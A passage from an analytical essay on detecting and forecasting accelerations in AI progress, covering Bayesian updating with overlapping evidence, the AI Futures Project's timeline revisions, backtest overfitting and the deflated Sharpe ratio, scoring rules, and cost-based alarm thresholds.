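METR's early report was the fastest, but it was based on about six models, so it could easily have been a false alarm. The break in the ECI took 20 months to detect, mostly because the index did not exist until October 2025. Epoch found the break about two months later.

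METR published its analysis of OpenAI's loss two days after the data appeared, so almost all of the delay came from the company's decision about when to publish. Anthropic's case is similar. If growth rises from 15 to 29 points a year, scores are 6 points above the old trend after about five months, so someone with quarterly access to the internal scores could have raised an alarm in the spring of 2026. The public learned in August only that the acceleration was below a factor of two, and got the full estimate in November. Better break tests would have saved little time in either case, but regular publication by the companies could have saved six months or more.

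### Which findings agree

The 2024 acceleration has the most support. It appears in the ECI, time horizons, and a mathematics index, and it still appears when the data are prepared differently. All three measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark, so their agreement is weak evidence of acceleration in other kinds of work.

Anthropic's acceleration appears in its internal index, its own estimate, and the public ECI, but these sources share many of the same models and benchmarks. Revenue is more independent. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But most of that speed-up comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, so revenue doesn't clearly confirm that Anthropic's research sped up in late 2025.

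Anthropic's measurements of different models on different text partly confirm the break in loss. The signal is weaker, but it is valuable because it is independent. The two companies may still have sped up for unrelated reasons.

The main contrary evidence comes from work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of time horizons with OpenAI and Google figures for real tasks their staff give to AI. For an 80% chance of success, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

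Naam's comparison covers only a few months and doesn't show that progress on benchmarks has slowed. Part of the gap may exist because real tasks are less clearly defined than METR's. But the work Naam examined is closer to the research that produces new models. If AI is improving more slowly at that work than at well-specified tasks, a doubled pace on the AECI will speed up later research less than would be expected from the index.

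## Updating a forecast without overreacting

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2's ECI record, METR's new time horizons and OpenAI's loss figures all came out between 5 and 22 November 2026. Some of this news came from the same models and benchmarks, so it justified a smaller change in forecasts than four separate surprises would have. A forecaster who missed this overlap could have become almost certain that AI would soon automate AI research.

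### One report, then a second

Take a forecaster who sees a 20% chance of a "fast world", in which AI automates AI research by the end of 2028. A report then announces a sharp acceleration. The forecaster thinks such a report had a 0.6 chance of appearing in the fast world and a 0.1 chance in a slower one, where noise or a one-off jump could have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

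P(fast | report) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12/0.20 = 60%

The same calculation is easier in odds. The forecaster starts at 1 to 4, multiplies by the *likelihood ratio* of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and gets 6 to 4.

If no such report had appeared, the probability should have fallen to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.72), or 10%. The forecaster gave a report a 20% chance of appearing, so the expected probability after the update was 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%, the same as before. Good forecasts always have this property, so a forecaster who expects the probability to be higher next quarter should raise it now.

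Now a second report finds the same acceleration in the same models. Multiplying by 6 again gives odds of 36 to 4, or 90%. That would be correct if the second report were independent evidence. But if the benchmarks happened to favour this year's models, both reports have the same error. The forecaster should estimate how likely the second report was, given the first. If that probability is 0.9 in the fast world and 0.75 in the slow one, the ratio is only 1.2, and the probability of the fast world rises from 60% to 64%.

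For numerical readings, the earlier formula for averaging indicators with related errors also gives a discount. If n readings agree and their errors are bell-shaped, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readings. With a correlation of 0.8, two readings are worth 1.11, which turns a likelihood ratio of 6 into 6^1.11, or 7.3, and the 20% into 65%. Five such readings would bring it to 68%. Someone who took the five as independent would arrive at more than 99.9%.

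Nobody knows the correlation ρ between two sources exactly, but listing what they have in common, such as models, benchmarks, data or analysts, helps in estimating it. A newspaper article about METR's assessment has a correlation of 1 with the assessment and adds no evidence. OpenAI's loss figures come from another company and another kind of measurement, so they should be discounted much less.

### A year of revisions at the AI Futures Project

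The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts along with its reasons for changing them, so outsiders can follow its updates in unusual detail. The group forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose, and two harder milestones. A company with a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

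According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing its scenario, which came out in April 2025. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

| Update | Milestone | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | 3 to 5 years later | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
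| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower bar for the milestone |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: to November 2027. Lifland: to January 2030 | Two new forecasting methods and some new evidence |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: from even odds before 2029. All now expect it in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

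*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the largest revision mainly to a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, which it says mattered more than new evidence. With median settings, the old model had put a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. The new model gave 2032. Eli Lifland's own forecast moved less because he had never fully trusted the old model. He had put the superhuman coder in 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and now put the Automated Coder in mid-2032.

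In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. They were responding to a new version of METR's time horizons and to Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had all kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

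The August revision was small compared with the uncertainty. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland and colleagues began using uplift and revenue, as well as time horizons, to date the milestone. They listed changes to the forecasting model separately. One change made very fast progress after automation less likely, because a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from a new algorithm. They also resolved an ambiguity in the forecast by specifying that the dates now assumed nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

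Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. But the agreement should count for somewhat less because he had chosen the settings for all three himself, and the group acknowledged that it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing, although it tried not to look at the results first. His fourth method, the pace of progress relative to *AI 2027*, partly repeats the other three because the measures behind it include time horizons, revenue and uplift.

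Someone who followed only the headline year could have missed the November revision. In August, Kokotajlo forecast automated coding for late 2027. In November, he and his colleagues expected automated research, a harder milestone, also in 2027. They put the chance of a TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

### Keeping only the futures that match

The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different settings for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Under the settings chosen in August, the November news was very surprising. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

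Lifland and colleagues derived the figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates that progress had doubled in speed and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. (Two to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.) Without changing the model, they kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, and the median arrival date for an SAR in those was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the simulations that matched the November figure alone.

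Filtering simulations applies Bayes' rule as if the measurement were exact, so a simulation that matches it keeps its full weight and every other one gets zero. But METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for the same 80% share, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the true speed-up is either 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2. Suppose also that METR's evidence would point to 1.7 half the time if the true speed-up were 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were 1.2. Evidence pointing to 1.7 then raises the probability of 1.7 to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.096), or 17%, whereas the filter sets it to 100%.

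The 4% is somewhat doubtful because it came from a model full of guesses. A forecaster who gave the model half the weight, and otherwise put the chance at 20%, would start at 12% and end at 41%. When a reading is far from what a model predicted, either the reading or the model may be wrong, and a hard filter rules out an error in the reading. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but couldn't settle on an explanation.

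They used other methods besides the filter, and their final forecasts were later than its median. A plain extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027, and self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. These methods overlap too, because the research-taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the same model and the automation figures come from the company that METR had assessed.

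### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions to measure AI progress against. Lifland and Kokotajlo express that progress as a pace, where 100% means events are keeping up with the scenario. The pace was about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% in July. In November, the speed-up caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures, read as one series, suggest that AI went from well behind schedule to well ahead of it within nine months.

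The February and July figures measure the same thing, an average over many predictions, so July's figure should replace February's, not count as additional evidence. The average covers quite different subjects. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. On a coding benchmark, the best model scored 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%.

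The averaging method matters as much as the new data. In February the group averaged over categories of prediction and estimated that progress was at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The scenario put full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to December 2027, while at 84% they become 25, which moves it to May 2027. By August the group estimated 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and method used. It had also removed some old predictions, so part of the rise since February could come from that change.

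An error in a recorded forecast can have a similar effect. METR's 80% time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the forecasters intended, but at 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous one they originally published.

The November figure compares only one measure with the scenario, how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Its closest counterpart in February, the uplift to software research, was among the measures that lagged behind, partly because the estimate of its starting point had been lowered. This one measure can fairly be said to have moved from behind schedule to ahead. But "five months ahead" is just METR's result on another scale, so anyone who has already updated on the METR assessment should not update again on the grading.

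### Moving too much or too little

We usually can't tell whether a forecaster was right to revise a forecast until long afterwards. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), proposed a test that uses only the forecasts themselves.

If p is the probability of an event, its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The movement of a forecast is the sum of its squared changes. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The reason is that the next forecast, q, must equal p on average, so that

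E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The rule holds in the earlier example. The forecast has a 20% chance of rising from 20% to 60% and an 80% chance of falling to 10%, so expected movement is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and falls on average to 0.12, which is also a difference of 0.04. But if the report appears, uncertainty rises to 0.24, so good evidence can leave a forecaster less sure than before.

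The next table follows three forecasters on an event that does happen. Each starts at 50%, so uncertainty falls by 0.25 in every case.

| Forecaster | Successive forecasts | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings too much | 50, 90, 20, 80, 40, 100% | 1.53 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 50, 60, 60, 40, 80, 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moves too little | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

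The first forecaster treats every piece of news as decisive and then reverses the update. The third looks sensible and calm, but after two or three updates anyone could have predicted the next one, so the forecaster was responding to the evidence too slowly.

The equality holds only on average, so a rational forecaster can be unlucky on a single question. But a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly has an expected movement of at most 0.25, and therefore at most about a one in six chance of moving 1.53 or more. The test is much more informative with ten or twenty questions.

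The test is hard to apply to the AI Futures Project because it needs the probability of a fixed event, and the group mostly reports median dates. It can be applied roughly to Kokotajlo's Automated Coder forecast. At the start of 2026 his median was late 2029, which implies a probability of about 50% that the milestone arrives by the end of 2029. His August range implies a little under 90%, so uncertainty fell by about 0.14. He made the change in two steps in the same direction, so his movement was less than 0.14 whatever the intermediate April figure was. This doesn't suggest that he overreacted, and if anything he moved too slowly. The earlier shift to later dates would add some movement, but the group gave it in years and for a slightly different milestone.

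### What the critics say

Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later, then back to about where they had started. The group defends these revisions as more than noise, saying that it had promised to update in both directions and had published its reasons each time. The test above supports this defense only partly, because it can show whether a forecaster moves too much but not whether the reasons are good.

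The other complaint is that the November revision rests on one METR report, and that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in it. Redacted evidence should count for less because outsiders can't catch mistakes in it. In the opening example, raising the chance of a mistaken report in the slow world from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the final probability from 60% to 43%. Lifland and colleagues made their argument conditional on METR being right, and called the report their biggest source but not their only one. That partly answers the complaint, but several of the other sources also depend on what Anthropic says about itself.

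*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to doubt how much of the acceleration AI had caused. His main alternative explanation is growth in computing power for experiments. If that had reached twice its trend level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. This alone doesn't weaken METR's findings much, since dividing its factor of 2 by 1.24 leaves 1.6 for everything else, close to METR's 1.7.

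Tadepalli's doubts about uplift are more serious. In one model of AI research, a 1.6-fold speed-up requires researchers to work seven times as fast. He calculates that a company in that position would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies that they work only about 1.3 times as fast. But OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. The figure is also for OpenAI rather than Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers probably work between 1.3 and 7 times as fast, which would make 1.7 too high an estimate of the overall speed-up.

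Tadepalli also objects that METR's findings provide little evidence about how easily an automated researcher could go on to master work where data are scarce or results are hard to judge, because METR studied AI research at one company. The findings therefore justify changing the forecast date for an SAR more than the date for a TED-AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly separates the conclusions. He updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating afterwards. He also points out that if AI labour caused the speed-up, better models must be adding more labour than he had thought, and that if none of AI labour, hiring or computing for experiments explains it, progress must have become easier to make. Counting the same speed-up as full evidence for both would therefore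 be double counting.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that forecasts moved in the right direction but that some people moved theirs too far. Mowshowitz puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many of the November revisions were late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Someone who had believed them would have expected roughly what METR found and had little to update. The record of earlier forecasts supports this. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that most of them predicted slower progress than occurred.

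### Keeping a record

The best protection against overreacting is to decide beforehand which results would change the forecast. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by August, but it had reached only a little over two. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in the past but not much faster, even though a new record had just come out. A forecaster can also write down in advance how likely each possible result would be if progress were fast and if it were slow, then use Bayes' rule to work out how much each result should change the forecast. This plan should include results that would lower the forecast and cover what to do if no new results arrive.

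Forecasters should also record the cause and size of each change. *We need Git for AI Timelines* complained that the April update had moved Kokotajlo's date by 18 months with too little explanation. The essay attributed about half of the shift to his lower bar for an Automated Coder, which he justified only by saying that Opus 4.6 was impressive. It proposed a shared public record, like the one Git keeps of changes to code, where forecasters log small changes as they make them. One of the group's members replied that they could update their website more often, but worried about the extra work.

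Dividing a revision among its causes takes some care. The table applies the two main April changes to a plain exponential trend. It starts from the essay's figure of 70 minutes for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 68 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 49 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 59 |
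| 4 months | 1 year | 43 |

Lowering the bar moves the forecast nine months earlier if the forecaster does it first, but only six if they change the doubling time first. The group's full model includes much more than these two changes, so its total shift was different. A log should include the order of the changes.

When new evidence arrives, a forecaster should first run it through the old model and publish the result, then change the model and publish the new result on the same data. In the situation of December 2025, this would have shown readers a small change from the evidence and a large one from the model, instead of a single shift of several years. Similarly, when a milestone's definition changes or a forecast gains a new condition, the forecaster should give at least one figure under both the old and new wordings so that the old series can continue.

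## Testing the monitor on past data

A monitor has many settings, such as which indicators to follow, how far back to start and where to put the alarm. One way to choose them is to run the monitor on past data and keep the settings that would have caught the accelerations of 2024 and 2025 soonest. Investors call this a *backtest* and have learned to distrust it, because many strategies that earned large profits on old prices earned nothing afterwards. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) showed that an analyst needs only a few tries to find a strategy that looks excellent by luck, and complained that analysts rarely report how many they tried.

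### Using only what people knew at the time

A backtest has *look-ahead bias* if it uses information that nobody had on the date being tested. For example, a strategy for trading shares in March will look better than it is if the test uses company profits that weren't announced until May. To avoid this, economists keep *vintages*, copies of a dataset as it stood on past dates.

The monitor should also keep vintages of AI data, because both benchmarks and their reported scores get revised. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since updated a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. Epoch AI first reported the best score of 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. A forecast of 69% would have been slightly too high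 against the original figure and slightly too low against the corrected one.

Changing testers can also distort a trend. The best score on FrontierMath was about 24% at the start of 2025, from OpenAI's own test of its o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of the year, from Epoch's test. But Epoch's highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. The year's gain was therefore about 22 points on Epoch's tests alone, and about 17 if the analyst mixes the two testers' scores.

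The problem is harder to see in capability indexes. New results can shift old models' ECI scores, so deleting the later models from today's file doesn't remove their influence. To find out how soon the ECI would have revealed the 2024 acceleration, an analyst has to refit the whole index for each past date, using only the scores that were public by then. The analyst also needs each score's publication date, which may be weeks after the model's release.

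### Walking forward through the data

In *walk-forward testing*, the analyst fits the monitor to the data available at an early date and records its forecast and any alarm. They then add the next month's data and repeat the process up to the present. Epoch compared its eight curves in a similar way. For a monitor, the record should include false alarms and detection delays as well as forecast errors.

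Even a careful test of this kind can mislead when the causes of progress change. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. The researchers chose one that predicts a model's popularity with users from its release date, then its benchmark scores from that popularity. For January 2026, they forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 66% on the hacking benchmark Cybench. The best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench.

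They also expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026. Models did so about a year earlier, though still within the wide 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. Almost all the AI models used to make these forecasts predated reasoning models, and Apollo Research warned that this could make the forecasts too low. They were too low for two of the three benchmarks. A backtest on one era gives little information about how well a method will work in the next.

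### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Investors often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its annual ratio measured over one year will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.

Suppose an analyst tries N independent worthless strategies and keeps the best. Bailey and colleagues give its expected result, in standard deviations, as approximately

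E = (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The best of ten worthless strategies is expected to score 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 is expected to score 2.5. A single worthless strategy would reach 2.5 only about once in 160 tries. More data reduces this effect, but slowly. With five years of returns, the best of 45 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1 over that period, which many investors would consider respectable.

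Holding back some of the data for a final test doesn't solve the problem if the analyst tests many strategies on it. At the usual 5% level, about one worthless strategy in twenty will pass. CFA Institute (2016) therefore warns that the usual cutoff, about two standard errors, may be too low after many tests. Harvey (2013) proposed giving reported Sharpe ratios a "haircut" to allow for the number of strategies tried.

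The best-known correction comes from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It asks how far a strategy's result exceeds what the luckiest of N worthless strategies would have achieved, and allows for the length of the record and for unusually shaped returns. The formula is

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ]

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, and T is the number of periods. γ₃ measures how lopsided the returns are (0 for a bell curve), and γ₄ measures how often extreme returns occur (3 for a bell curve). Φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The hurdle SR₀ is E from the previous formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials.

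Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 (0.43 monthly) over five years of monthly returns. If it was the only strategy tried, the hurdle is zero and the DSR is 99.9%. If it was the best of ten, the DSR is 95%, and if it was the best of 100, 78%. The returns are the same in all three cases, and the DSR shows how much weaker the evidence becomes as more strategies are tried. It isn't quite the probability that the strategy works, which would also depend on how plausible the strategy was beforehand.

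### An analyst with many choices

Someone looking for an acceleration in AI can easily run 100 trials by combining five indicators, five start dates and four kinds of curve. These trials overlap heavily, so they count for much less than 100 independent ones. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.8, the best result will on average be √(1 − 0.8) × 2.5, or about 1.1, standard deviations above the mean when there is no acceleration. Five independent trials would give about the same result.

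METR published its whole range of estimates for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.1 to 2.9, but a less careful analyst could have published only the 2.9.

Tuning a monitor to past breaks is riskier still, because there are so few of them. If 100 worthless versions of a monitor each had a 30% chance of raising an alarm at about the right time for any given break, about nine would have a perfect record, catching both the 2024 acceleration and Anthropic's in 2025.

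The simplest protection is to log every version of the monitor, including the ones that failed, and report how the conclusion varies among them. A stronger one is to stop changing the monitor and wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. This method would suit AI well, since developers now release several new frontier models every six months.

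### *The Validation Crisis*

*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) applies these ideas to well-known forecasts of advanced AI. Saks, a quantitative developer, took up the subject after several of his own trading strategies had done very well in backtests and then failed. He criticizes forecasters for fitting a trend to one period and extending it into the next without holding back any data to test it. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* used progress from 2019 to 2023 to project AGI by 2027.

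Saks estimates how many versions of a forecast its author might have tried and calculates a DSR. He then widens the forecast's interval by a factor of 1 + d, where d is 1 − DSR. To allow for regulation, he widens the interval by another 20% and shifts it later by about four months.

| Forecast | Interval Saks starts from | Interval after widening | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, AGI | 2025 to 2029 | 2024 to 2030 | 1.54 |
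| Cotra (2020), transformative AI | 2031 to 2100 | 2022 to 2128 | 1.53 |
| Cotra (2022), transformative AI | 2030 to 2100 | 2020 to 2141 | 1.73 |
| Davidson (2023), length of an AI takeoff | 1 to 10 years | −0.2 to 18 years | 2.02 |

Before doing the calculations, Saks registered a prediction that the DSR step alone would make Aschenbrenner's interval at least 2.3 times as wide. It made the interval only 1.285 times as wide. Saks reports the failure prominently and blames his overconfidence, since he had chosen 2.3 by intuition. But the prediction would have failed for any forecast, because d is never more than 1 and the DSR step can therefore at most double an interval.

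The factors deserve little weight because they depend on an assumed ratio. A forecast of an arrival date has no series of returns from which to calculate a Sharpe ratio, so Saks has to assume something like one. He uses a ratio of 2.5 and twelve observations for all four forecasts. With a ratio of 2, his formula would widen Aschenbrenner's interval by a factor of 1.61 instead of 1.285, and with a ratio of 3, by a factor of only 1.12.

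Some of the starting intervals are also doubtful. Aschenbrenner gave no 95% interval, so Saks constructed one. For Davidson, he treated the range from the 25th to the 80th percentile as a 95% interval. On a bell curve, a real 95% interval would be about 2.6 times as wide, so Davidson's own uncertainty may already have been larger than the "corrected" interval.

The DSR step also extends every interval only towards later dates. A one-sided correction makes sense in finance, because picking the best of many backtests always makes the strategy look better than it is. But a forecaster choosing among curves could just as easily end up with a date that is too late.

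The book is self-published, and no journal has reviewed it. Its code is public and comes with hundreds of automated tests, but these check the arithmetic, not whether the method suits AI forecasts. Saks acknowledges much of this, labels the results speculative, and says that one of his assumptions failed its own validation study. He also notes that METR's doubling time held up when METR enlarged its task collection by a third and re-scored the same models.

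He is still right in general that a forecast chosen from many versions is less certain than its published interval suggests. The most useful part of the book is probably his list of what forecasters should publish in advance: the full forecast, the method and data vintage, the alternatives they tried, and a date and rule for judging the result, all in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

### How forecasters did on 2025

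Forecasts that people made before the outcome avoid look-ahead bias altogether. In the contest where Cotra came third, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's analysis compares the median forecasts with what happened. The starting benchmark values below include scores from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

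| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

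The forecasters were nearly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even if they had tripled the correct figure, which was the top of the growth rates many of them assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Their largest proportional error was on public concern about technology, which they expected to be about three times as high as it was.

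Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The comparison leaves out real sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040. It also covers only one year, and people who agree about next year's benchmark scores may still disagree about how much those benchmarks matter.

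Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On average across the seven quantities, 77% of these intervals contained the outcome, which looks like good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. There were also only seven outcomes, so a surprise in any of them made many respondents wrong at once.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The survey's respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than always answering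 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives a worse 0.30. If the rule used the plain distance between p and y instead, reporting 70% would give 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so forecasters would score better by exaggerating. Another proper rule, the *logarithmic score*, is −ln of the probability given to what happened, and it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does.

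For a number such as next quarter's index score, forecasters can use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. It applies the Brier rule to every possible threshold ("will the index be below 165? below 166?") and adds up the results, so lower scores are better. Epoch's September trend pointed to about 168, with a typical error of 3. The actual record was 174, which gives that forecast a CRPS of 4.4 points. A more confident forecast of 168, with a typical error of 1, would score 5.4. Had the record been exactly 168, the more confident forecast would have scored better, with 0.2 compared with 0.7.

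A score means little without a comparison. A monitor should at least beat a naive rule, such as assuming that last year's rate will continue. If it can't, its extra indicators and equations aren't improving its forecasts.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

A trader can test a strategy on about 250 daily returns a year from each of thousands of shares, whereas Epoch's trend line had only thirteen record-setting models. If a walk-forward test uses the first five to fit the trend, it can check only eight forecasts. If the monitor's 90% intervals are accurate, there is an 81% chance that at least seven of the eight outcomes will fall inside them. If the intervals really cover only 70% of outcomes, the chance is still 26%. Seven out of eight is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration.

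AI progress also has only one history. Investors can take a strategy that worked on American shares and test it on Japanese ones, but there is no second AI industry with separate discoveries on which to test a monitor. Investors can also calculate a strategy's Sharpe ratio from its daily gains and losses. AI will automate AI research for the first time only once, so forecasters of that event have to invent an equivalent measure.

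Competition also weakens patterns in financial data but raises benchmark scores. Traders who discover a profitable pattern tend to trade it away, so a published strategy often gets weaker, whereas AI developers train for popular benchmarks. Forecasters who expect this can still misjudge how much scores will rise. Some survey respondents allowed for it on SWE-bench Verified, which companies like to feature in announcements, and overestimated the score.

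The consequences of error also differ. An investor who rejects a good strategy loses a possible profit and can wait for another, but a monitor that requires overwhelming evidence may not detect an acceleration until it is too late to prepare. The more trials we run, the less confident we should be in a claimed break, but that doesn't mean we should ignore every break that fails a strict test.

### Judging someone else's monitor

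- Ask for the data as they stood on the date of each past forecast. If only today's revised file exists, treat the backtest as an upper limit on how well the monitor would have done.
- Find out how many indicators, start dates, curves and thresholds its makers tried, and whether the result survives in most of them.
- Look for forecasts they published before the outcome, with a rule for judging them. A few of these are worth more than a long backtest.
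- Compare its scores with those of a simple trend line.
- Count the false alarms and the missed breaks, as well as the successes.
- Check whether the test covers both the period before reasoning models and the one after.
- See whether developers could have trained for the measures it relies on.

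## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding who checks them

Even with a well-tested monitor, someone has to decide in advance how to respond to its readings. An alarm rule needs to specify a threshold, how sure people must be that progress has passed it, a response, and a condition for ending the response. If any of these is missing, people will have to choose it after seeing the reading, when they already know which choice suits them.

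### Weighing a missed alarm against a false one

Suppose a company plans to respond if AI progress reaches twice its old rate. Let p be the probability that it has, F the cost of responding when it hasn't, and M the cost of failing to respond when it has. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pM, so responding is cheaper when

p > F/(F + M)

The last two columns of the table give the lowest estimate that should set off the alarm when the typical error is 0.3 or 0.5. These thresholds apply if the errors follow a bell curve and there is no other evidence about the true rate.

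| Cost of a missed alarm | Respond when p exceeds | Alarm level, error 0.3 | Alarm level, error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a false alarm | 80% | 2.25 | 2.42 |
| The same as a false alarm | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 times a false alarm | 20% | 1.75 | 1.58 |
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% | 1.62 | 1.36 |
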